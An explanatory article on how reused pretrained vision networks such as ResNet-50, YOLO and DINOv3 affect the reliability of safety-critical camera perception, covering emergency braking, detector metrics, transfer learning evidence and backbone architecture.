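# Reliability of widely reused vision networks in safety-critical perception

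## What a camera perception system does and what makes it safety-critical

A camera perception system is software that turns camera images into a description of the surroundings that a machine can act on, such as the locations of people, cars and lane edges. Cars use such systems to brake for pedestrians. Developers also build them for trains, industrial machines, medical devices and aircraft that find the runway by camera. Most of these systems now rely on deep neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer sets from example images.

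Most developers adapt a published network rather than design one from scratch, so products from unrelated companies can contain the same component. How reliable that component is depends on what the products share and on what counts as a failure in a system whose errors can injure people.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision is imminent, is a good example because it does one simple thing and is very common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 carmakers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles they sell in the United States weighing up to 10,000 pounds. The US rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) will also require new light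 vehicles to have a version that brakes for pedestrians.

### From the camera to the brakes

Carmakers publish little about how their braking systems work internally, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one that is fully open. SMIRK is a pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and the researchers released its code, images and safety documents. The simulated road is less cluttered than a real one. SMIRK's sequence of steps follows an earlier reference design that the team chose for its relevance to industry.

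SMIRK has a forward-facing camera and a radar. The radar tracks objects ahead and measures their distance and relative speed. The software uses these measurements to compute the time to collision, which for an object straight ahead is the distance divided by the closing speed. At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK allows for, a person standing 78 metres ahead is four seconds away. When the time to collision drops below four seconds, the software passes the latest 752 by 480 pixel camera image to a detector, the network that finds objects.

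The detector is YOLOv5s, a small member of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. Its first part, the backbone, turns the image's pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that respond to patterns such as edges and textures. The middle part, the neck, combines features at several scales so that one network can find both a nearby adult and a distant child. The last part, the head, outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box of the same class. SMIRK ignores any box with a confidence below 0.448, a threshold its developers chose to hold false detections to about one per thousand images.

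A single frame is weak evidence for braking hard, so most systems include a tracker, which links successive detections of the same object into a track with a position and a speed. In SMIRK the radar supplies the track, whereas a car with only cameras has to build it from the bounding boxes.

SMIRK runs two more checks before it brakes. First, a second network compresses the image and rebuilds it. A large error in the rebuilt image suggests that the original does not resemble the training images, so SMIRK rejects the detection. Simple rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian floating in the air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first possible frame every time and still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of those collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards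 a car doing 16 metres per second, so even a correct and immediate detection came too late to prevent the collision.

### Four things that two products can share

When engineers say that two products "use the same network", they may mean quite different things.

They may mean the architecture, which is the network's layers and the connections between them, without any learned numbers. YOLOv5s has 191 layers and room for about 7.5 million learned numbers. Borg and colleagues used this architecture unchanged and trained it from scratch on their own simulated images. Another firm could train the same architecture on photographs of warehouse workers and get entirely different learned numbers.

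A network's weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, determine what it computes. Developers often start from weights that someone else has published. The publisher has pretrained the network in a long run on a large general dataset, and the developer fine-tunes it in a shorter run on images of the new task. If a maker of surgical cameras and a maker of railway sensors both download the same weights for ResNet-50, a widely used backbone, they also share its architecture, since the weights fit no other. Both networks inherit any effects the pretraining images had on the weights. Fine-tuning will make the two sets of weights differ, though how much depends on the training.

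Two products can also share training data and nothing else. One company might train a YOLO detector on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, while another trains a detector of a quite different design on the same photographs. The values the two networks learn may all differ, but if the photographs contain hardly any people in wheelchairs, neither network has had much chance to learn what they look like.

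Finally, there are the software libraries that train and run networks. SMIRK uses PyTorch, a common library, for its detector and another, Alibi Detect, for its check on unfamiliar images. Two firms with their own designs and images may both depend on PyTorch, so a defect in a shared routine, such as one that resizes images, could affect both products.

The remedy depends on the cause. A corrected library may fix a software defect in every product that installs it, while a gap in the training data requires new images and retraining for each product.

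### How engineers score a detector

A detector can go wrong in two basic ways. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object for which the network outputs no adequate box. A false detection, or false positive, is a box that matches no real object. To tell a match from a near miss, engineers compare the predicted box with a reference box around the real object, usually one that a person has drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes have in common divided by the area that they cover together:

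$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and separate boxes an IoU of 0. A common rule, which SMIRK also follows, accepts a match at 0.5 or above. Two ratios then summarise the result. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. With TP for true positives (correct boxes), FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

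$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

In an example image of three pedestrians, Ann, Ben and Cem, a detector outputs four boxes. The last box covers only Cem's head and chest. His reference box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000 pixels. The predicted box lies inside it and measures 40 by 40, or 1,600 pixels. The IoU is 1,600 / 4,000 = 0.4, which is too low to count as a match.

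| Box | Confidence | Best overlap | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Ann, IoU 0.8 | correct | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | none (a road sign) | false | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.70 | Ben, IoU 0.6 | correct | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | Cem, IoU 0.4 | false | 2/4 | 2/3 |

With all four boxes, precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.67, and only Cem is missed. If the developer keeps only boxes with a confidence above 0.9, precision rises to 1 but recall falls to 0.33, because the detector now misses Ben as well. Every detector has this trade-off between precision and recall, and someone has to choose the threshold that sets it.

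Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it does not depend on the choice of a confidence threshold. Here precision is 1 over the first third of recall and 2/3 over the second third, and the detector never reaches the last third, so AP = 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.56. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.80 for cars, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.68. Some benchmarks, including COCO, also average over several IoU thresholds.

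These scores are useful for comparing detectors but are rather poor measures of danger. The box on Cem counts as an error, yet a car on course to hit him should brake for it. Borg and colleagues found real examples of this and concluded that false detections in tests of the network do not translate directly into false braking by the car. Averages can also hide bad cases. SMIRK's detector reached an AP of 0.994 on 208,884 test images, but its recall was only 0.84 in the 1,031 images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the frame while entering or leaving.

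### Hazards, operating conditions and the safety case

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. A function is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. The label depends on the use, so the same YOLO detector file is safety-critical in a braking system but not in a system that counts shoppers.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK: a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", which is emergency braking with no pedestrian in the way. They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe but noted that the driver can still brake. The driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking, which can also be fatal. Reducing one hazard can increase the other. Within 80 metres, SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images cut false detections in the final tests from 330 to 23 but raised missed detections from 210 to 2,972, and the system still met its targets.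 A team more concerned about missed pedestrians might have set the check differently.

All these numbers hold only within a system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for which developers design it. SMIRK's ODD covers only a rural asphalt road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Its test results can't be assumed to hold at night in a town.

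A related problem, distribution shift, can arise even inside the ODD. It is a difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert report, gives three causes. The training data may leave out part of the ODD. They may come from a simulator, whose images differ from real ones. This is one reason SMIRK should not be used in a real car. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital with many rural patients or veterans installs an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. Training tends to favor accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common.

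Developers bring all this together in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues followed a University of York method that calls for 34 items, from data requirements to test logs. Engineers from a company that had no part in training the network ran the final tests. These used simulated figures, such as a child and a construction worker, that were not in the training images. Even a safety case for one pedestrian on an empty road required a large set of documents. Much of that documentation is specific to the camera, training set and road, which matters to anyone who hopes to reuse the network along with its evidence.

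### Broken parts and insufficient performance

Traditional safety engineering focuses mainly on faults, in which a part stops doing what its specification says. For example, a cable comes loose, a memory chip flips a bit, or a programmer's mistake crashes the software. But a perception system can also cause a hazard when every part works as designed, because it does not perform well enough for the scene. The car industry has separate standards for faults (ISO 26262) and insufficient performance (ISO 21448).

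Night tests on three 2023 cars show the second problem. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk, varying its clothes and the street lighting. The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. When the mannequin wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down under any lighting.

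The Honda's brakes and sensors were evidently working. According to the table in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the car slowed by 95% on average when the mannequin wore white under modest street lighting. The car had also earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's regular night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline, but they could not establish the cause. They tested only three cars, and no public evidence links the failures to any particular network.

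Crash records show the same pattern. IIHS found in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but no fewer at night on roads without streetlights. In tests by the motorists' association AAA, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. In the same tests, the effects of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the main deadline for the braking rule from 2029 to 2031, partly because 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

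Most perception failures are probably of this kind, because hardware rarely breaks, while a learned detector has some error rate on every trip. The National Academies trace some of these errors to the images themselves, since fog or distance can leave too little information. They attribute the rest to gaps in the training data, wrong labels, or accidental patterns, as when a network for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. They conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the system has to allow for its errors. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, adopt a definition that treats such an insufficiency as a property of the trained model. If that is right, other systems that reuse the model's weights may have the same weakness.

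Integrity levels set how strict the development process must be. The car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A up to D (the strictest), and aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), from E up to A (the strictest). A stricter level requires more checks on the development work, but it does not by itself make a detector find more pedestrians.

A component with a low ASIL can still cause harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its fault analysis assigned no ASIL to unintended activation because the driver remains responsible. Yet if the perception software wrongly identifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go of the wheel where they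 still need to steer, and severe injuries can follow without any fault in the hardware or software. The engineers therefore required diverse sensing methods to confirm that the car is inside its ODD.

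## Why a few backbones and detectors became the default

Engineers who want a camera to recognise something rarely have enough labelled images, because drawing a box around every object or tracing the outline of every defect is slow and expensive. One of the datasets used in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026), photographs of flawed rubber rings, had just 158 training images. A large network can memorise a set that small without learning anything useful about new images.

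A developer who starts from published, pretrained weights needs far fewer images of the new task. ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and a network pretrained on them already produces useful features. Research groups publish such weights for free, and anyone can download them in minutes.

### How much pretraining helps

The benefit of ImageNet pre-training depends heavily on how many labelled images a developer has. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) compared two versions of the same detector trained on COCO. One started with ImageNet weights in its ResNet-50 backbone, and the other started with random weights, which is called training from scratch. The scores below are COCO's version of average precision (AP), in percent.

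| COCO training images | AP with ImageNet weights | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Pretraining nearly tripled the final score with 1,000 images but made almost no difference with 10,000 or more. The smaller runs used training settings that suited the pretrained version, but this does not explain the gap, because using the best settings for training from scratch on 1,000 images raised the score from scratch only to 5.4.

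The 10,000 figure isn't a general rule. COCO images contain about seven labelled objects each, while images in PASCAL VOC, an older collection, contain about two. On PASCAL VOC, with 15,000 training images, the pretrained detector still scored 82.7, compared with 77.6 for the one trained from scratch. Training from scratch also took about three times as many steps on the full COCO set. He and colleagues called ImageNet pretraining a "historical workaround" for a lack of data or computing power, and many developers still lack one or both.

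Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested the common assumption that a network with a higher ImageNet score will also do better on other tasks. They compared 16 networks on 12 image classification datasets, each with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. When they froze the pretrained weights and trained only a final classifier, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. When they fine-tuned the whole network, it was 0.96.

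This gave engineers a simple rule, which was to use the network with the best ImageNet score that their hardware could run. But the rule worked less well for publicly available weights. Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they froze public weights instead, the correlation was low and not statistically significant, because the publishers had used different training settings.

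Pretraining also saved time. Fine-tuned networks needed about one seventeenth as many steps as networks trained from scratch to come close to their best accuracy. But the gain in final accuracy was sometimes tiny. On a set of 196 car models, one network scored 93.3% after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch. Better architectures kept some of their advantage even without pretrained weights, particularly on larger datasets.

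By 2023 engineers had many more backbones to choose from. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) compared public backbones in more than 1,500 training runs. The tasks included classifying satellite images and medical X-rays, detecting objects in COCO, and finding cars in real street scenes after training on video game images. To combine results across tasks, the paper measured how many standard deviations each backbone's score was from the average.

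Three backbones performed best in the comparison. Two of them, ConvNeXt-Base and SwinV2-Base, were trained on a larger labelled version of ImageNet, and the third came from CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Backbones that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, which gives engineers in different industries another reason to choose the same ones. The comparison left out very large networks and long training runs because most engineers can't afford them. The top three did better partly because they were trained on larger datasets. Among backbones trained on datasets of similar size, self-supervised ones, which learn from images without human labels, did better than supervised ones.

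### Recent comparisons with DINOv3

DINOv3 is a family of self-supervised backbones that Meta released in 2025. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) froze the largest one and trained only a comparatively small detector on top of it. This system scored 65.6 on COCO, against 65.4 for the best earlier system. Its lead was larger, 66.4 against 64.0, on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object under six types of distribution shift. The rival systems also had pretrained backbones, so these results compare pretraining methods and don't test whether pretraining itself helps. The frozen backbone has 7 billion parameters, over 900 times as many as the YOLOv5s in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, so a car would need a much smaller model.

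Meta also released smaller backbones trained to imitate the large one. Gharbage and colleagues tested one of these, ConvNeXt-T, on industrial tasks. They compared it with the same network using ImageNet weights instead of DINOv3 weights, and with ResNet-50, the conventional choice. The table shows scores after fine-tuning the whole network. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the first two rows show overlap with the true defect area and the last two show versions of average precision.

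| Task | ResNet-50, ImageNet weights | ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet weights | ConvNeXt-T, DINOv3 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on steel | 63.3 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Defects on rubber rings | 73.9 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Aeroplanes seen from above | 78.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| Casting defects in X-rays | 24.4 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

DINOv3 weights gave the best result on the three tasks with ordinary colour images, but ImageNet weights were better on X-rays. With a frozen backbone the X-ray gap was much larger, 21.3 for ImageNet against 7.9 for DINOv3. Each combination had only one run, so differences of a point or so may be chance. On the steel and rubber images, ResNet-50, a design from 2015, came within two points of the best result. A factory with a working ResNet-50 system would gain little on such images by replacing it.

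Results from other fields are also mixed. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that DINOv3 was best at separating surgical instruments from the background, while other methods were better at telling the parts of an instrument apart. In *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026), larger frozen backbones outlined berries and bruises more accurately, but detection of berry clusters was very poor at every backbone size.

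*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a safety-critical use, though only in simulation. A safety filter overrides a machine's planned action when it predicts a collision or another failure. The team built such filters on several pretrained backbones, including ResNet-50 and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Backbones trained from scratch for the task could match or beat frozen pretrained ones. Fine-tuning the pretrained backbones made the filters substantially better at avoiding collisions, and DINOv2 did well across all the tasks.

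The case for starting from published weights is strong when labelled images are scarce and the new images look like ordinary photographs. It is weaker for X-rays and for developers with large datasets of their own. None of these studies tested a finished safety-critical product.

### Benchmarks, libraries and chips

Engineers use pretrained networks because data is scarce, but so many use the same ones partly because researchers have long judged backbones by the same two tests. They pretrain a new design on ImageNet, then attach it to a standard detector and fine-tune it on COCO. *VisionHOPE* (September 2026) still follows this procedure and compares its new backbone with eleven others. The procedure produces ready-made weights and scores that engineers can easily compare. It also favours designs that suit everyday photographs, because both datasets contain such images.

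Software libraries make the popular choices even easier to use. The best-known collection of backbones is timm, a PyTorch library now maintained by Hugging Face. With timm, an engineer can swap one backbone for another by changing a name in the code. A design that isn't in the library may take days to get working. In October 2026, timm had 37,300 stars (bookmarks by users) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the tracking site Star History.

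Chips have a similar effect. A camera in a vehicle or on a station platform often runs its network on a small, low-power chip that handles some layer types much better than others. The engineer has to convert the network into the chip's own format, and an unusual layer can make the conversion fail or the network run slowly. Chip makers therefore publish networks they have already converted.

*Fast Person Detection Using YOLOX With AI Accelerator For Train Station Safety* (Achmadiah, Setyawan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that relies on this kind of support to warn when people cross the yellow line on a platform. The prototype uses YOLOX, a published detector, with COCO data and a Hailo-8 chip, whose maker offers pretrained networks as ready-to-run files. The detector took 21 milliseconds per image on this chip and 54 on an Nvidia board. That difference gives engineers a good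 reason to choose a detector that the chip maker already supports.

### Licences and the safe choice

Licensing also limits which models a company can use. The code of timm and YOLOX is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company sell products containing it without publishing its own code. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and several later YOLO versions, uses the stricter AGPL-3.0. Anyone who distributes a product built on AGPL code must release the product's source code under the same terms, so a manufacturer that wants to keep its code private has to buy a commercial licence from Ultralytics or choose another detector.

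The licence on a network's code does not always settle how its weights may be used. ImageNet's terms restrict the images to non-commercial research and education, and timm's maintainers warn that it is unclear what this means for weights trained on them. Meta's own licence for DINOv3 allows commercial use with some conditions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that models with no licence information made up 31% of 2025 downloads in its sample of the most popular models on Hugging Face. A well-known network with clear terms is easier for a company's lawyers to approve.

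Engineers probably have a more personal motive too. If a project built on ResNet-50 goes badly, few managers will blame the engineer for choosing it, but an engineer who picked an obscure network may have to explain why. It is hard to measure how much this matters, but checking the alternatives properly certainly takes a lot of work. Goldblum and colleagues needed over 1,500 training runs, and a small team with a deadline will usually copy a choice that worked for someone else.

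### Counting reuse

Download counts show that reuse is concentrated in a few models. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day for each model. About 0.3% of the models (2,875) accounted for half of all downloads. Downloads were still concentrated in July 2026, when the top 100 models had 53% of the downloads among the 3,000 most-downloaded models, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

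These figures cover every kind of model, and most downloads are of language models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025) breaks down downloads by model type for these 50 publishers, which account for 80% of the site's downloads. Vision models made up 21% of the publishers' downloads and object detectors only 0.9%. The detector figure understates their use, because many engineers get detectors elsewhere, such as from Ultralytics or GitHub.

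A high download count is also weak evidence of what people use a model for. Adetailer, a package of YOLO detectors, tops Longpre and colleagues' all-time ranking with 2.9% of downloads, and may well be the most downloaded set of detectors on the site. People mainly use it to find faces and hands in AI-generated pictures so that another program can redraw them, which has nothing to do with safety.

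Software can also inflate the counts, because some programs download a model every time they run an automatic test, whether or not anyone uses it. Bourdois counted over 45 billion downloads across the whole site, about 20 times the total in Longpre and colleagues' data. Most of the difference probably comes from repeated downloads. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) adds that some researchers may use the site only to store versions of their own work.

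Another approach is to trace which models descend from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) draws family trees from a dataset of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each adapted model to its parent. The trees have large gaps because most models on the site have no listed parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share that do at under 30%. When a vision classifier or similar model has a known parent, its developers have usually fine-tuned all of the weights, so any of them may differ from the parent's.

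Program code also provides good evidence that reusing pretrained models is routine in open software. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) draws on a dataset of 28,575 GitHub projects that use pretrained models from Hugging Face or PyTorch's own collection.

But none of these methods can measure use inside commercial products. If a carmaker downloaded a set of weights once, copied it to its own servers and installed the fine-tuned result in a million cars, the public download count would rise by one. A student's script that downloaded the same file every night would raise it by 365 a year.

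### What real systems are known to use

Most manufacturers don't name the networks in their products, but Tesla partly described its own at a public event in August 2021. Its engineers said that images from the cars' cameras first went through a RegNet, a backbone design that Facebook researchers had published, and then through a BiFPN, a published Google design for combining features at several scales. Tesla trained the network on recordings from its own cars that its own staff had labeled. It did not say whether training had started from published weights. The company has since rebuilt much of its driving software, so this description may be out of date.

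The US company comma.ai sells a device that adds driver assistance to existing cars. Its software, openpilot, is open source, and anyone can download the weights of its driving model. The company trains the model itself on drives that its customers upload. In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022), Chen, Tang and colleagues identified the model's backbone as EfficientNet-B2, another published Google design, though later versions of the model have changed.

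Two other open driving systems use published detector designs. Autoware, which companies and universities use to build self-driving vehicles, includes a camera detector based on YOLOX. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, has included detectors based on YOLO. Baidu also runs commercial robotaxis under the Apollo name, but they may not use the same detectors as the public code. Companies that build vehicles with Autoware can also replace or retrain its detector.

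The clearest examples of direct reuse are research prototypes. One is SMIRK, which uses the YOLOv5s architecture. Another is the platform warning system that Achmadiah and colleagues tested on video from a metro station, though it is not in use there. These prototypes show which components engineers choose first, but a company may replace all of them before selling a product.

This raises a serious objection to the idea that many safety-critical products contain the same network. The largest developers have the most labelled data, and He and colleagues' results suggest that published weights would add little to their final accuracy. Tesla and comma.ai both took a published design and trained it on their own recordings. If other large companies do the same, their products share an architecture but differ in weights and training data.

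The objection is weaker for smaller developers. A firm that makes inspection machines and has 158 labelled images can't train a good network from scratch, so it almost has to start from someone else's weights. The same is probably true of many medical and railway projects, where labelled images are hard to get. Even a large company might start from published weights to save time, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. Public evidence confirms that a few companies use shared architectures in products on the road. It is reasonable to infer that many smaller companies use shared weights, but nobody has counted them.

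## How a pretrained backbone extracts features

A backbone's architecture and weights determine which features it computes from an image, and the rest of the detector receives only those features. If they contain no information about a distant pedestrian, later layers cannot detect her. ResNet-50 computes its features with convolutions, while the largest DINOv3 model is a vision transformer, a newer design.

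### Convolutions and residual blocks

A convolution applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. At the edge between a dark coat and a bright wall, each row of pixels under the filter might have the values 10, 10 and 200. Each row then contributes −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, and the total is 570. On the bare wall, where every pixel is 200, the total is 0. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges but not to flat areas.

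A filter computes a weighted sum at each position in its input, and these sums form a new grid called a feature map. A layer has many filters and produces one map, or channel, for each. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, for a total of 9,408 weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the network's errors. Filters in later layers cover all the channels of the previous layer, so they can combine edges into corners, and corners into wheels or faces.

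More layers allow more complex features, but beyond a certain depth, extra layers used to make networks worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The deeper one made more errors on new images (28.5% against 27.9%). It also made more errors on its training images, so memorisation was not the cause. In principle, a 34-layer network can match an 18-layer one because the 16 extra layers can copy their input, but training failed to find that solution or a better one.

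The team's remedy was the residual block, which adds the block's input to the output of its convolutions:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the block's two or three convolutions compute from it. A block copies its input when F(x) = 0, which training can reach by pushing the weights towards zero. Otherwise, F only has to learn a correction to x. If x is (5, 2) and the best output is (5, 3), the convolutions have to produce the difference, (0, 1), rather than the full output. This change added no weights and cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%.

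Textbooks often give a second reason. Training works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the error, and this signal can fade on the way. The added x gives the signal a direct path, because the slope of F(x) + x is the slope of F plus 1. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that fading explained their results, since the signals in their plain networks had not faded, and they left the exact cause open. Even with residual blocks, adding layers doesn't always help. On a set of tiny images, a 1,202-layer version fitted its training images almost perfectly but made more errors on new ones than a 110-layer version did.

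### From shrinking maps to a feature pyramid

ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks in four stages. Each block uses a 1 by 1 convolution to reduce the number of channels, for example from 256 to 64. It then applies a 3 by 3 convolution to the smaller set of channels and restores the original number with another 1 by 1 convolution. A block of this size has about 70,000 weights, whereas a single 3 by 3 convolution on all 256 channels would have about 590,000.

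The maps shrink because some layers move their window two cells at a time, which halves the width and height. The number of channels grows in compensation. A 640 by 640 image gives these maps:

| Part of ResNet-50 | Map size | Channels | Image pixels between cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 320 × 320 | 64 | 2 |
| Stage 1 | 160 × 160 | 256 | 4 |
| Stage 2 | 80 × 80 | 512 | 8 |
| Stage 3 | 40 × 40 | 1,024 | 16 |
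| Stage 4 | 20 × 20 | 2,048 | 32 |

To classify an image, the network averages the last map over all positions and turns the resulting 2,048 numbers into class scores. A developer building a detector removes this final step and keeps the maps.

A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 5 by 12 cells in the stage 1 map but is narrower than one cell in the stage 4 map. The stage 4 map has the features that best separate a person from a post, while the stage 1 map locates edges precisely but contains little information about what they belong to. In *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016) proposed a feature pyramid that combines the two.

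A feature pyramid network starts with the coarsest map and uses a 1 by 1 convolution to reduce its 2,048 channels to 256. It then doubles the map's size from 20 by 20 to 40 by 40 by copying each cell into a 2 by 2 block. Another 1 by 1 convolution reduces the stage 3 map to 256 channels, and the network adds the two maps cell by cell. Repeating these steps produces 80 by 80 and 160 by 160 maps. A final 3 by 3 convolution smooths each result. Every map has the same number of channels and contains information from the deepest layers, so one detection head can run on all of them.

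Lin and colleagues tested the pyramid in a detector that first proposes candidate boxes and then classifies them. The pyramid raised the average recall of the candidates by 8.0 percentage points overall and by 12.9 for small objects. Downloadable backbone weights usually don't include a pyramid, so developers train those layers themselves. Two products with the same ResNet-50 weights may therefore differ in how well they find small, distant people.

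### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) showed that a backbone can work with almost no convolutions. Its vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. A 640 by 640 image gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies each patch's values by a learned matrix to get a feature vector, called a token. It then adds a learned position vector, because the later steps would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and ends up holding a summary of the whole image.

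The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the "Base" model. Each layer begins with attention, which mixes information between patches. The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for patch i is a weighted average of the values of all patches:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

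where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose there are only three patches, and the first one's scores (the terms inside the exponentials) are 0 with itself, 2 with the second patch and 0 with the third. The exponentials are 1, 7.4 and 1, so the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The first patch takes most of its new information from the second. In a real image, the first patch might show a hand and the second the arm it belongs to.

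Each layer computes several such averages in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then passes every token separately through a small two-layer network. Each step adds its input to its output, as a residual block does.

The backbone outputs one feature vector per patch, which makes a 40 by 40 grid for this image. The grid has the same spacing as the output of ResNet-50's third stage, but there are no finer or coarser maps. A developer who needs a feature pyramid has to build one from this grid. For example, the animal detector in *Overhead Wildlife Locator (OWL)* (2026) rescales the patch features of a DINOv3 backbone to several sizes and merges them with convolutions.

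Finer patches or larger images would help with small objects, but attention would then need much more computation. With 1,600 patches, each averaging step involves about 2.6 million pairs of patches. Doubling the image's width and height gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs.

Vision transformers also need more pretraining data. A convolution is built to assume that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn most of this from examples. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained theirs on ImageNet alone, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. Few companies have that many images, so switching to transformers probably makes them more dependent on published weights.

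### What pretraining rewards

Two networks with the same architecture can compute very different features, because pretraining strengthens the features that help with the pretraining task. The three main kinds of pretraining use class labels, captions, or images alone.

When trained with class labels, the network outputs a probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its error is −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct class. Training therefore rewards any feature that helps tell the classes apart, but does not directly reward recording an object's position, its distance or what else is in the picture.

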